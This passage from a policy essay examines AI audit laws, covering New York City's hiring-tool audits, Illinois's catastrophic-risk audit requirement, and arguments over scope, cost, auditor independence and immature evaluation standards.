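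New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, considers the law a warning. Its report *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether their tools fell under the law, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a missing report was a violation. Illinois avoids some of this problem by using thresholds for revenue and computing, which leave developers less room to argue that its law doesn't apply.

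CDT describes three ways a badly designed assessment system can fail: it can overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. The Illinois audit has trouble with at least the second. It concentrates on catastrophic risk, so an auditor could approve a developer whose chatbot was making thousands of lonely people more dependent on it. The third failure is also easy to imagine, since Cooley tells its clients that an audit can reduce the risk of questions from regulators. A clean report from a friendly auditor could make an attorney general less likely to investigate.

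Cooley also warns that an audit report may show regulators where to look and become evidence in court. A developer that expects this may involve its lawyers early, put less in writing and tell the auditor only what it has to. Aviation and medicine have long struggled with the same problem. A law could give companies some protection for flaws they disclose and repair promptly, and punish concealment severely. Companies would then argue about what counts as prompt.

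Cost is a strong objection to requiring audits of small companies, but not of large ones. If an audit cost $2 million, a hypothetical figure, it would take 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers and 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $5 million in sales. Illinois exempts the start-up, but this means a small company with a dangerous model doesn't need an audit either. A lighter check that depended on the model's abilities would cover such companies, if someone could measure those abilities cheaply.

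The lack of settled auditing standards is a more serious objection. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend as notoriously difficult. Ziosi and colleagues think legislators face an evidence dilemma, because acting too early can entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. They favour the approach in California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. They also think California needs to strengthen the assessment bodies that this checking depends on.

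This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law. It is a much weaker argument against requiring audits at all, because evaluators learn how to examine companies by examining them, and developers are more likely to cooperate if they have to. It also isn't a reason to let developers choose and pay their own auditors, since legislators can ban that without knowing how to measure a model's alignment. Illinois has a year before its first audits to change that part of its law.
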